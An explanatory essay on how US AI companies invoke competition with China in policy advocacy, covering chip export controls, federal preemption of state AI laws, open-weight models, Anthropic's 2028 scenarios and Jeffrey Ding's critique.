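# How frontier AI labs use democracy, China and national security in their policy advocacy

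## What the labs say and where the argument came from

Leading American AI companies often describe AI development to governments as a contest between democracies and China, and present the policies they want as ways for the democracies to win. Companies were already making this argument in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Since then they have used it to ask for public money, lighter regulation, and both tighter and looser controls on chip sales. Critics say the argument serves the companies' own interests and encourages a dangerous race.

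Recent versions of the argument stress different things. In OpenAI's March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that a good federal plan could ensure that American AI "built on democratic principles continues to prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, which governs the People's Republic of China, or PRC.) In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his main worry was that authoritarian governments might "build AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US". Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, wrote in a manifesto that a policy delaying American releases by even a month risked "letting foreign models race ahead", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

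Lehane wrote about the values that AI systems carry, Amodei about which state has the stronger systems, and Zuckerberg about the speed of American releases. Zuckerberg did not name China, though Axios took him to mean it. All three passages use the race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States (or democracies) and China that one side must win.

### The terms of the dispute

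Frontier labs are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their supplier Nvidia, which designs the chips most of these models run on, has its own version of the argument. Lehane wrote in 2025 that American companies were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people.

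Training and running these models takes computing power ("compute"), which comes mainly from advanced chips. Lehane gave the rule of thumb that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that rule, each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the resources needed, so if one gain takes ten times the resources, two take a hundred times. Chips are therefore the obvious thing to withhold from a rival, and the United States does so through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Amodei argues that China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and so cannot build more powerful models than the US unless it gets American chips.

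Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can partly make up for limited compute because it needs far less than training from scratch. Amodei estimates that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but cannot bring China level with the US.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. If a developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download it, modify it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell closed models, whose weights they keep private.

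"Democratic AI" is OpenAI's phrase, since used more widely, for AI that is built by companies in the US and allied democracies and supposedly carries those countries' values. Lehane listed three principles behind it: a free market with fair competition; freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, in return for following common safety standards; and a bar on governments using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. "Democratic" here is closer to "liberal and market-based" than to "controlled by voters". The list does not mention elections or legislatures, and only the competition and safety standards in it would limit the power a company might gain from AI.

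### From Beijing's plan to DeepSeek

China's State Council released a national AI plan on 20 July 2017. In the English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition". It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion RMB. The Council also conceded that China lacked high-end chips and major original results, and it called for laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing AI's safety. American advocates have mostly cited the plan for its 2030 goal, as Altman did in 2024 and Lehane in 2025.

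The earliest reported use of the argument by a frontier lab dates from the same year. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which was then a small non-profit, reportedly warned American intelligence officials that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race framing, takes the story from the New Yorker, along with one official's later conclusion that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese project, and describes the episode as an attempt to deceive. That description goes further than the evidence. The unnamed official's judgement, published years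 later, supports the view that Altman made a claim the agencies could not confirm, but it does not establish that he knew the claim was false.

In 2017, Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned that a US-China AI race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

Zuckerberg used the China argument to oppose regulation in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to CNN's transcript, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), he accepted simpler privacy notices, fuller control for users and special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition. But he said American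 companies must still be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Press photographers also captured his notes, and Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* reproduces his answer to calls for breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Quartz found this surprising because Zuckerberg had spent years courting Beijing. By 2020 he was also arguing from values, telling Congress in testimony reported by Fortune (2020) that China was building an internet "focused on very different ideas" and exporting it.

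Around this time, the language used to describe US-China competition in AI was becoming more confrontational. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks review major policy documents and 62 academic publications, and trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 Wired article. They distinguish it from looser talk of competition. Calling the competition a cold war or an arms race treats the other state as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures, which ordinary commercial rivalry would not.

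In 2021 these measures won official backing from the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." According to Transformer, the commissioners asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

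In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A Cairo Review essay hostile to the controls traces them to two ideas. One was compute governance, the proposal to steer AI development by controlling the hardware it needs. Its early proponents feared misuse by anyone, and the focus narrowed to China only in 2021 and 2022. The other was a search for choke points, technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily replace. Transformer also notes that Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls, had worked at Schmidt's commission. So the policy came mainly from researchers, think tanks and government. Lab staff had some part in developing the ideas (Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, helped write a 2018 report that drew attention to compute), but in the Cairo Review's account OpenAI and Anthropic began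 to drive the policy only as it gathered pace.

ChatGPT appeared a month after the controls. According to Transformer, senior officials then grew more concerned about AGI, and a belief spread among them that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance.

Altman gave the argument its best-known form on 25 July 2024, in an essay for the Washington Post. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat*, quotes it at length. Altman set a future in which the US and its allies spread AI's benefits against one in which authoritarian states use AI to entrench their power, and wrote: "There is no third option". If authoritarians took the lead, he warned, they could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons. He proposed four steps:

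- security measures to protect the lead of a US-led coalition;
- far more infrastructure, from data centres to power plants;
- a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment;
- new bodies to set norms for AI worldwide, with the organisation that administers internet names as one example.

In an accompanying interview with Axios (2024), Altman complained that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants". GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* judged the argument familiar and the policy requests more detailed than before. The argument relies heavily on the "no third option" line, which leaves little room for the two camps to agree on common limits, although the fourth step is a slight move in that direction.

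By December 2024 Altman was backing Donald Trump to help America defeat China in AI (Pringle, 2024). Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released R1 that day, an open-weight model close enough to American ones to alarm Washington. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". On 21 January Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War."

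### What the documents can show

Trump signed an order on 23 January 2025 that called for an AI Action Plan, and the White House invited comments on what to put in it. The comment period closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, has published 10,068 responses, including Lehane's paper.

Submissions like this are the best evidence of what a company wants, because they make specific requests of a particular agency, but they are weaker evidence of what it believes. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, and Lehane opened by quoting the president's order. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the paper, but a company that wanted the same policies for other reasons would also have had a strong incentive to write this way. Lehane now asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material,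 neither of which was among the four steps in Altman's July 2024 essay.

Executives' essays explain their reasoning at more length and let readers compare their positions across years, as with Amodei's 2017 warning and his later advocacy. Testimony is useful because someone else asks the questions. Zuckerberg's notes also show that he had the China point ready before any senator spoke. Advertising mainly shows who paid for it and what they expected would persuade an audience. Meta, for example, funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race with China in 2025. None of this material can show by itself that it led an official to change a policy.

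### Four programmes that share the framing

Companies draw at least four policy programmes from the contest with China, and several companies support more than one.

Anthropic is the leading corporate advocate of restricting China's access to AI technology. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a ban on sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against smuggling, and measures to deter industrial-scale distillation. On this view, being ahead means having the more capable models.

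The second programme is lighter regulation at home. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills in early 2025 and asked for federal law to override state law (preemption) for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership. He argued that the state laws give China an advantage because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

The third programme is to spread American AI abroad, and its measure of success is market share. Lehane wanted as much of the world as possible to build on "democratic infrastructure". Sacks said victory means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which comprises chips, data centres, models and software.

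The fourth is the release of open weights. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and many other companies argued that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem reaching every sector of the economy. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and did not mention China by name. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed within days and Anthropic did not.

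These programmes conflict. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while Zuckerberg objects to a delay of even a month. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to take both sides, backing open models while selling closed ones. The conflict was already present in Lehane's paper, which proposed barring China from "democratic AI systems" and, a few lines later, making open models readily available to developers in friendly countries, but nobody can keep openly published model weights from China.

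The sharpest disagreement is over chip exports. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks similarly held that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Anthropic wants tighter controls. Nvidia and Anthropic both start from the premise that the United States must stay ahead of China. Whether that premise supports looser or tighter controls depends on how soon Chinese firms could replace the chips they are denied, and on whether being ahead means having the strongest models or supplying most of the world's AI.

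## Anthropic's case for keeping democracies ahead through chip controls

Anthropic's side of the dispute with Nvidia rests on an argument that Dario Amodei has been developing in essays since October 2024. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that outperforms people at almost all cognitive work is probably only a few years away.
2. A government that controls such AI could automate repression at home and gain a decisive military advantage abroad.
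3. Computing power is the main limit on who can build it.
4. Companies in the US and allied democracies control the supply of advanced chips and of the machines that make them.
5. By withholding both from China, democracies can therefore gain a lead, and the lead will let them bargain over how the world uses AI.

Premise 3 is partly about what governments can control. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. China has excellent engineers and plenty of electricity, but the US government has little control over either.

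### The entente strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do. Its section on government is gloomier. Amodei expected AI to improve health almost as a matter of course, but he saw no similar reason for it to favour democracy or peace, and he thought that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. Democracies therefore needed the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrived. (He prefers that term to AGI.)

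Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s had offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. Amodei called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

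A temporary lead would be enough for this plan if it lasted until the adversaries settled. Amodei said little about what China might do as it fell behind, and a government that expects to face a militarily superior coalition has reasons to act before the coalition is ready. The physicist Max Tegmark soon replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was "fundamentally flawed" and would damage American security.

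In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei again proposed a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. This time he added conditions for membership, including a rejection of AI-powered repression, and hoped that the whole world would eventually join. He also endorsed two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls.

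### DeepSeek and the falling cost of models

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important, days after DeepSeek seemed to have refuted the case for them in January 2025. The controls had looked pointless because DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $6 million, which suggested that China could nearly match American models cheaply.

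Amodei started from scaling laws, which describe the same relation between resources and ability as Lehane's rule of thumb. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods shift the whole curve, so one that doubles efficiency lets a $5 million model solve 40%. Amodei guessed that such gains cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. But a smarter model is worth so much that developers spend as much as before, or more, to train a better one. The developer with more chips therefore stays ahead even as methods get cheaper.

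Amodei reckoned that DeepSeek's V3 fitted this trend. It came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. A year of ordinary progress should make a comparable model three or four times cheaper, and V3 was also somewhat weaker, perhaps by a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a cost eight times lower would have been unremarkable. Amodei knew what Anthropic's own model had cost (a few tens of millions of dollars), but he was judging DeepSeek from outside and as a competitor. His estimate describes the gap only as of January 2025.

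He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If China did not, the US and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a while, and might use it to build still better AI and make their lead last.

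Controls therefore had to stop millions of chips but could still work if tens of thousands got through. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Nvidia had sold some of them legally, and others had very likely been smuggled. Amodei thought that a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle and that even $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide. Later evidence makes this look optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures measure computing power, not the number of chips smuggled, but the middle estimate would be about a third of China's total.

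### Automated repression and the North Korea comparison

Amodei argued for the second premise at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that autocrats are limited by what people will agree to do for them, and that AI has no such limit. He described four tools: swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda that an AI companion tailors to one person over years, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He ranked the CCP first among the actors he feared, because China combines advanced AI, autocracy and an existing surveillance state. He ranked democracies second and also listed AI companies. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.

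Amodei was not confident that nuclear weapons could deter an AI-assisted conquest. AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment for retaliation. He also did not think defenders could rely on their own drones and cyberdefences unless they had comparably powerful AI. He added that even a stable balance between blocs would leave each government free to repress its own people. His own policy has the same problem, because an American lead might deter China abroad but would not by itself protect anyone inside China, where the state already uses weaker AI for surveillance.

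He called chips and chipmaking tools the "single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period to fall within those years. When people argued that chip sales spread American technology, he replied that this was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

He made the same comparison at Davos on 20 January, weeks after President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. "I think this is crazy," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted that Nvidia was by then a major investor in Anthropic. The comparison holds only if the AI trained on an H200 soon brings decisive military power, which is the point in dispute. Unlike a warhead, the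 chip is not itself a weapon, and it can run a bank's chatbot as well as train a military model.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic makes this argument most fully in *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. The company expects "transformative AI" (which here means much the same as powerful AI) to arrive by 2028, and *2028* describes two scenarios for that year.

| | Democracies far ahead | China close behind |
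|---|---|---|
| Models | American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing | Chinese models trail by only a few months |
| Chips | Washington has closed loopholes, and smuggling is getting harder | Chinese labs smuggle American chips, rent them abroad or buy them under looser rules |
| Adoption | AI drives rapid growth in the US and its allies | China puts AI to work faster, in its economy and its military |
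| World market | Most countries run on American AI; Chinese firms sell to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Security | Defenders use AI to close off Chinese hackers' access | Chinese military hackers gain more access to infrastructure in most countries |

Anthropic asks for three things to bring about the first scenario:

- tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement against smuggling and an end to Chinese labs' use of controlled chips in foreign data centres;
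- measures to keep Chinese labs from using American models and to deter them from distilling those models;
- continued government promotion of American AI exports to the rest of the world.

Foreign data centres matter because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not done so when Anthropic published.

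The company dislikes the word "race", because it sees no finish line. It prefers to speak of a contest on four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. Intelligence matters most in its view. If American labs made a leap in 2028, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies could use the interval to set rules for AI, and Washington would have more leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. (Anthropic also expects a lead to make cooperation on safety easier.)

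Anthropic estimates that the United States currently leads by "at least several months". In its second scenario, the bad outcome for 2028, Chinese labs have cut that lead to a few months. Much of the danger comes from how much more powerful AI has become by then, and from China's faster adoption of it.

### Where the figures come from

Anthropic says that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The numbers come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip on the two companies' published product plans by the number he expected them to make. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and would make 50% more each year. He used a middle case and a high case for Huawei. Anthropic's figures are from the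 high case, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In the middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its computing power is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

So Anthropic chose the figures less favourable to its own argument. McGuire advocates export controls, and product plans may not be carried out, but a separate estimate supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

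The other prominent number is an American advantage in computing power of roughly 11 to 1, which Anthropic says the US would have if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic credits the number to "one study", which it does not name in the text, but it is in line with other estimates. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the current ratio somewhere between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, projected an American lead of only 3 to 1 at the end of 2025, but it was counting AI chips, and the gap in computing power was larger. A ratio of 11 to 1 is also compatible with Huawei's 4%, or 25 to 1, because that figure covers one company's output in one year, whereas China's total includes chips that its firms have imported or smuggled.

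Anthropic does not show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months. In 2025 Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, which allows a rough check. Suppose a Chinese lab has an eleventh of its American rival's computing power and equally good methods. If its computing power stayed the same, better methods alone would bring it to the rival's present level in about 21 months. If its computing power also grew fourfold a year, it would get there in about 10 months. On these assumptions, even a 12-month lead requires China's computing power to grow less than threefold a year. Tight controls might slow growth that much, but the present ratio would not secure a 12-month lead by itself.

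### Jeffrey Ding's reply

Two weeks after Anthropic published its paper, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, attacked it in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* mocks the company by comparing it to a church whose members never question their beliefs, but it also raises several substantive objections.

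Ding first questions the date. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now the company was writing about 2028. Ding, who has worked on AI governance since 2017, jokes that AGI has been two years away the whole time. The forecast has slipped by less than that implies, a year at most. Anthropic expects the technology to already exist by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates, and in June 2026 Amodei thought that another year or two of scaling would probably be enough. Models also improved a great deal in the 17 months between Amodei's two forecasts. With access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025.

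Ding also disputes how quickly armed forces could put AI to use. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new military capability into the field in "weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies (those that eventually change most of the economy, like electricity) and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, the case for controls weakens, because China has time to build its own chip industry and protect its supply chains against future controls. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concedes that many of AI's effects on society may come a few years after the technology itself, though that is a much shorter delay than the decades in Ding's cases.

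In Anthropic's second scenario, China adopts AI faster than the US, but Ding argues that China's record suggests it would be slower. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and in forthcoming work Ding finds that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. This is the most damaging objection, because Chinese models in the second scenario are still slightly weaker than American ones, and much of the threat comes from faster adoption. Anthropic points to AI+, Beijing's programme for spreading AI through the economy, but the programme's existence doesn't show that it will succeed.

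Finally, Ding asks why Anthropic offers only two scenarios, since China could keep pace in AI without repression spreading around the world. He quotes two scholars of the internet, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who note that the internet failed to liberate China, Russia and Iran, and who doubt that Chinese infrastructure would make other governments authoritarian if they weren't already. Ding also doubts that "American AI" and "Chinese AI" are separate, since the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from China's Moonshot. He does not describe other futures, but Amodei's own essays do, including one in which a democracy turns AI on its citizens. Ding's evidence on adoption also suggests that a future in which China has strong models but is slow to use them is at least as likely as either of Anthropic's scenarios.

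The best answer to Ding is that no earlier general-purpose technology, such as electricity, helped to improve itself. AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei, and Anthropic expects progress to compound as more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better methods and then to models that are better at AI research. Ding grants that this could make AI different, but points to OpenAI's experience of building a software product with no hand-written code. For a time its three engineers spent every Friday clearing up bad AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents. A whole economy or army would need far longer to adjust. A reader commented under the post that Ding had still not taken rapid self-improvement seriously.

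Ding's history is a good guide to economic and most military power, because factories and armies have to retrain people and buy equipment. It is a poor guide to cyberattacks, since a model that finds flaws in software can be dangerous as soon as it exists. It is also a poor guide to how fast a lead in AI research might grow, because a lab can speed up its own research without waiting for anyone else to change. Amodei was once closer to Ding's view. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that this would matter less than people imagine because things other than intelligence would limit its effects.

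### Whether the controls work

Nvidia objects that controls push China to build its own chips, and changes in market share support this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia has told investors it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Nvidia had 66% of the country's AI chip market in 2024. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) puts Chinese suppliers on course for nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026, and says that China's AI industry has responded to the restrictions by speeding up its efforts to become self-sufficient.

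Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the 2022 controls and that China still cannot make enough. Chinese chipmakers have no access to extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot produce high-bandwidth memory at scale. The early spending shows that Beijing wanted independence anyway, but the controls may still have pushed China further toward it, since a Chinese company that could buy Nvidia's chips freely had little reason to buy Huawei's.

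The two companies are also measuring different things, share of the Chinese market and total output. Chinese suppliers can dominate a market that few foreign chips enter and still make only a few per cent of what Nvidia makes. Nvidia's objection has little support so far when measured by quantity. McGuire points out that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing power than its best existing chip, perhaps because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had illicitly made the core of the earlier one. The objection is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, although Nvidia will also get more computing out of each unit of memory.

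It is less clear that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on Nvidia, because Beijing is also keeping the chips out. It has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. In December 2025, McGuire interpreted China's refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip as a negotiating tactic to get better ones. But in August 2026, with the better H200 on offer, TrendForce still found its delivery to China "highly uncertain". That looks more like a settled policy of replacing Nvidia than a negotiating tactic.

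If the sales did go ahead, they would add substantially to China's supply of AI chips. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the new American rules allow at most a million, which would still be about four times China's own production for the year. The paper also warns that American buyers could get less computing power, because memory is so scarce that each new H200 for China could displace more advanced chips with 1.7 times its processing power.

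The controls have done less for the American lead in models, which Anthropic cares about most. American labs have around ten times China's computing power but are only several months ahead. Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. The rough calculation above, which uses Amodei's own figures, gives a lead of about 10 months when both sides' computing power is growing quickly. The actual lead is not far from that, so it doesn't necessarily show that computing power matters less than Anthropic believes.

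It is also uncertain whether the controls created the gap in computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese labs' shortage partly to a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. McGuire says instead that Chinese companies spend little because they cannot buy the chips. Their reported orders favour his view. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese buyers had asked for more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, at around $27,000 each. The total, about $54 billion, is slightly more than Alibaba's three-year budget.

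## The case for lighter rules at home to beat China

Export controls are one way to stay ahead of China, by slowing it down. The other is to speed up American companies, and Lehane's March 2025 paper for OpenAI is mostly about how the government could do that. Lehane makes five proposals and ties them all to China, some much more closely than others.

### OpenAI's five proposals

Lehane first proposes that AI companies volunteer to work with a single office in the Department of Commerce, perhaps a remodelled AI Safety Institute (a small federal body that tests frontier models). The office would test their models, compare them with foreign ones, share classified intelligence about threats and make it easier to get government contracts. Companies that took part would get protection from liability and exemption from state laws on the security of frontier models, though Lehane concedes in a footnote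 that only Congress can override state law. He links the proposal to China through the uneven enforcement of state laws, which he calls "regulatory arbitrage". But Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most of the top companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for similar testing under Biden. Washington would therefore have been giving up state regulation in return for testing it largely had.

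The export proposal would revise Biden's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 countries were in the top tier and could import American AI chips without a cap. Lehane would admit any country to this tier that committed itself to democratic AI principles and was unlikely to let chips leak to China. Members would also keep Huawei's chips out of their data centres. The middle tier would hold only countries with a record of leaks, and China and a few allies would stay in the bottom tier, unable to import the chips. In business-plan terms, he describes the whole world except China and its allies as the "total addressable market", and the countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails" as the "serviceable" one.

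Lehane asks the government to defend AI training on copyrighted works as fair use, arguing that Chinese developers will use the same works regardless of American law.

The infrastructure chapter has the longest list of requests, including government loans, tax credits and guaranteed purchases of computing power, and a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up the building of power lines, which can take ten years or more. The list also includes "AI Economic Zones" where new power plants could skip some federal environmental reviews, perhaps under a national security waiver. Lehane argues that hundreds of billions of dollars are waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that if America is slow the money will go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP".

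Finally, Lehane wants federal agencies to buy more AI. Security approval for a cloud product takes 12 to 18 months in the federal government, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He proposes a faster approval route, temporary waivers and quicker security clearances for the labs. He also wants the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data. He supports this by citing China's ambitious targets for using AI in its own administration and military.

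Transformer's count of more than 30 mentions of China is correct. The words "PRC", "CCP", "China" and "Chinese" occur 36 times, or 33 if a phrase like "CCP-controlled China" counts only once. Nineteen of the 36 are in the five-page cover letter. The export chapter has ten, copyright four, infrastructure two, preemption one and government adoption none. The one mention in the preemption chapter concerns economic espionage, not state laws, so without the letter, the chapters on preemption and government adoption would be an ordinary business complaint about red tape.

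### What the other companies asked for

Google wanted much of the same relief but hardly mentioned China. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) describes a "global AI competition" and warns that America's lead "is not assured", but it names China only twice, both times in a passage about the risk that foreign holders of wrongly granted American patents could use them to obstruct American companies. Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models and argued that developers should not be liable when customers misuse their products. It also wanted other governments to accept tests carried out by a company's home government instead of repeating them. Since Google could argue for preemption without invoking China, the argument does not depend on China.

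Meta was much blunter, claiming that open models are "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Most of its submission argued against restricting such models. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Meta also asked federal agencies to use open models and asked the president to declare AI training fair use by executive order. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out the company's position in a blog post about the diffusion rule.

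Anthropic used competition with China to argue for more government involvement. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. It concluded that the government needed to be able to test powerful foreign and domestic models quickly.

| Company | Rules at home | Chip exports | Use of China |
|---|---|---|---|
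| OpenAI | Voluntary federal scheme that overrides state laws on frontier models | More countries in the top tier; ban on Huawei chips | 36 mentions; a contest with the CCP |
| Google | Federal law overriding the states; rules for particular uses of AI; no liability for customers' misuse | Objected to the diffusion rule as a burden on American cloud companies | Two mentions, both about patents |
| Meta | No restrictions on open models | No export controls on open models | A race that DeepSeek could win by setting the world's standard |
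| Microsoft | Outside the scope of Smith's post | More countries in the top tier; more money for enforcement | Chinese companies renting chips from small data centres in Asia and the Middle East |
| Anthropic | Government testing for national security risks; security standards for labs | Lower limits for the middle tier; a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip | Smuggling, and R1's answers about weapons |

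The companies disagreed most about chips. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to loosen the diffusion rule for friendly countries, Anthropic wanted to tighten it for the middle tier, and Google disliked the whole rule. Just Security compared the submissions by theme and lists OpenAI, Google and Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as explicit supporters of preempting state laws. Anthropic is not on that list.

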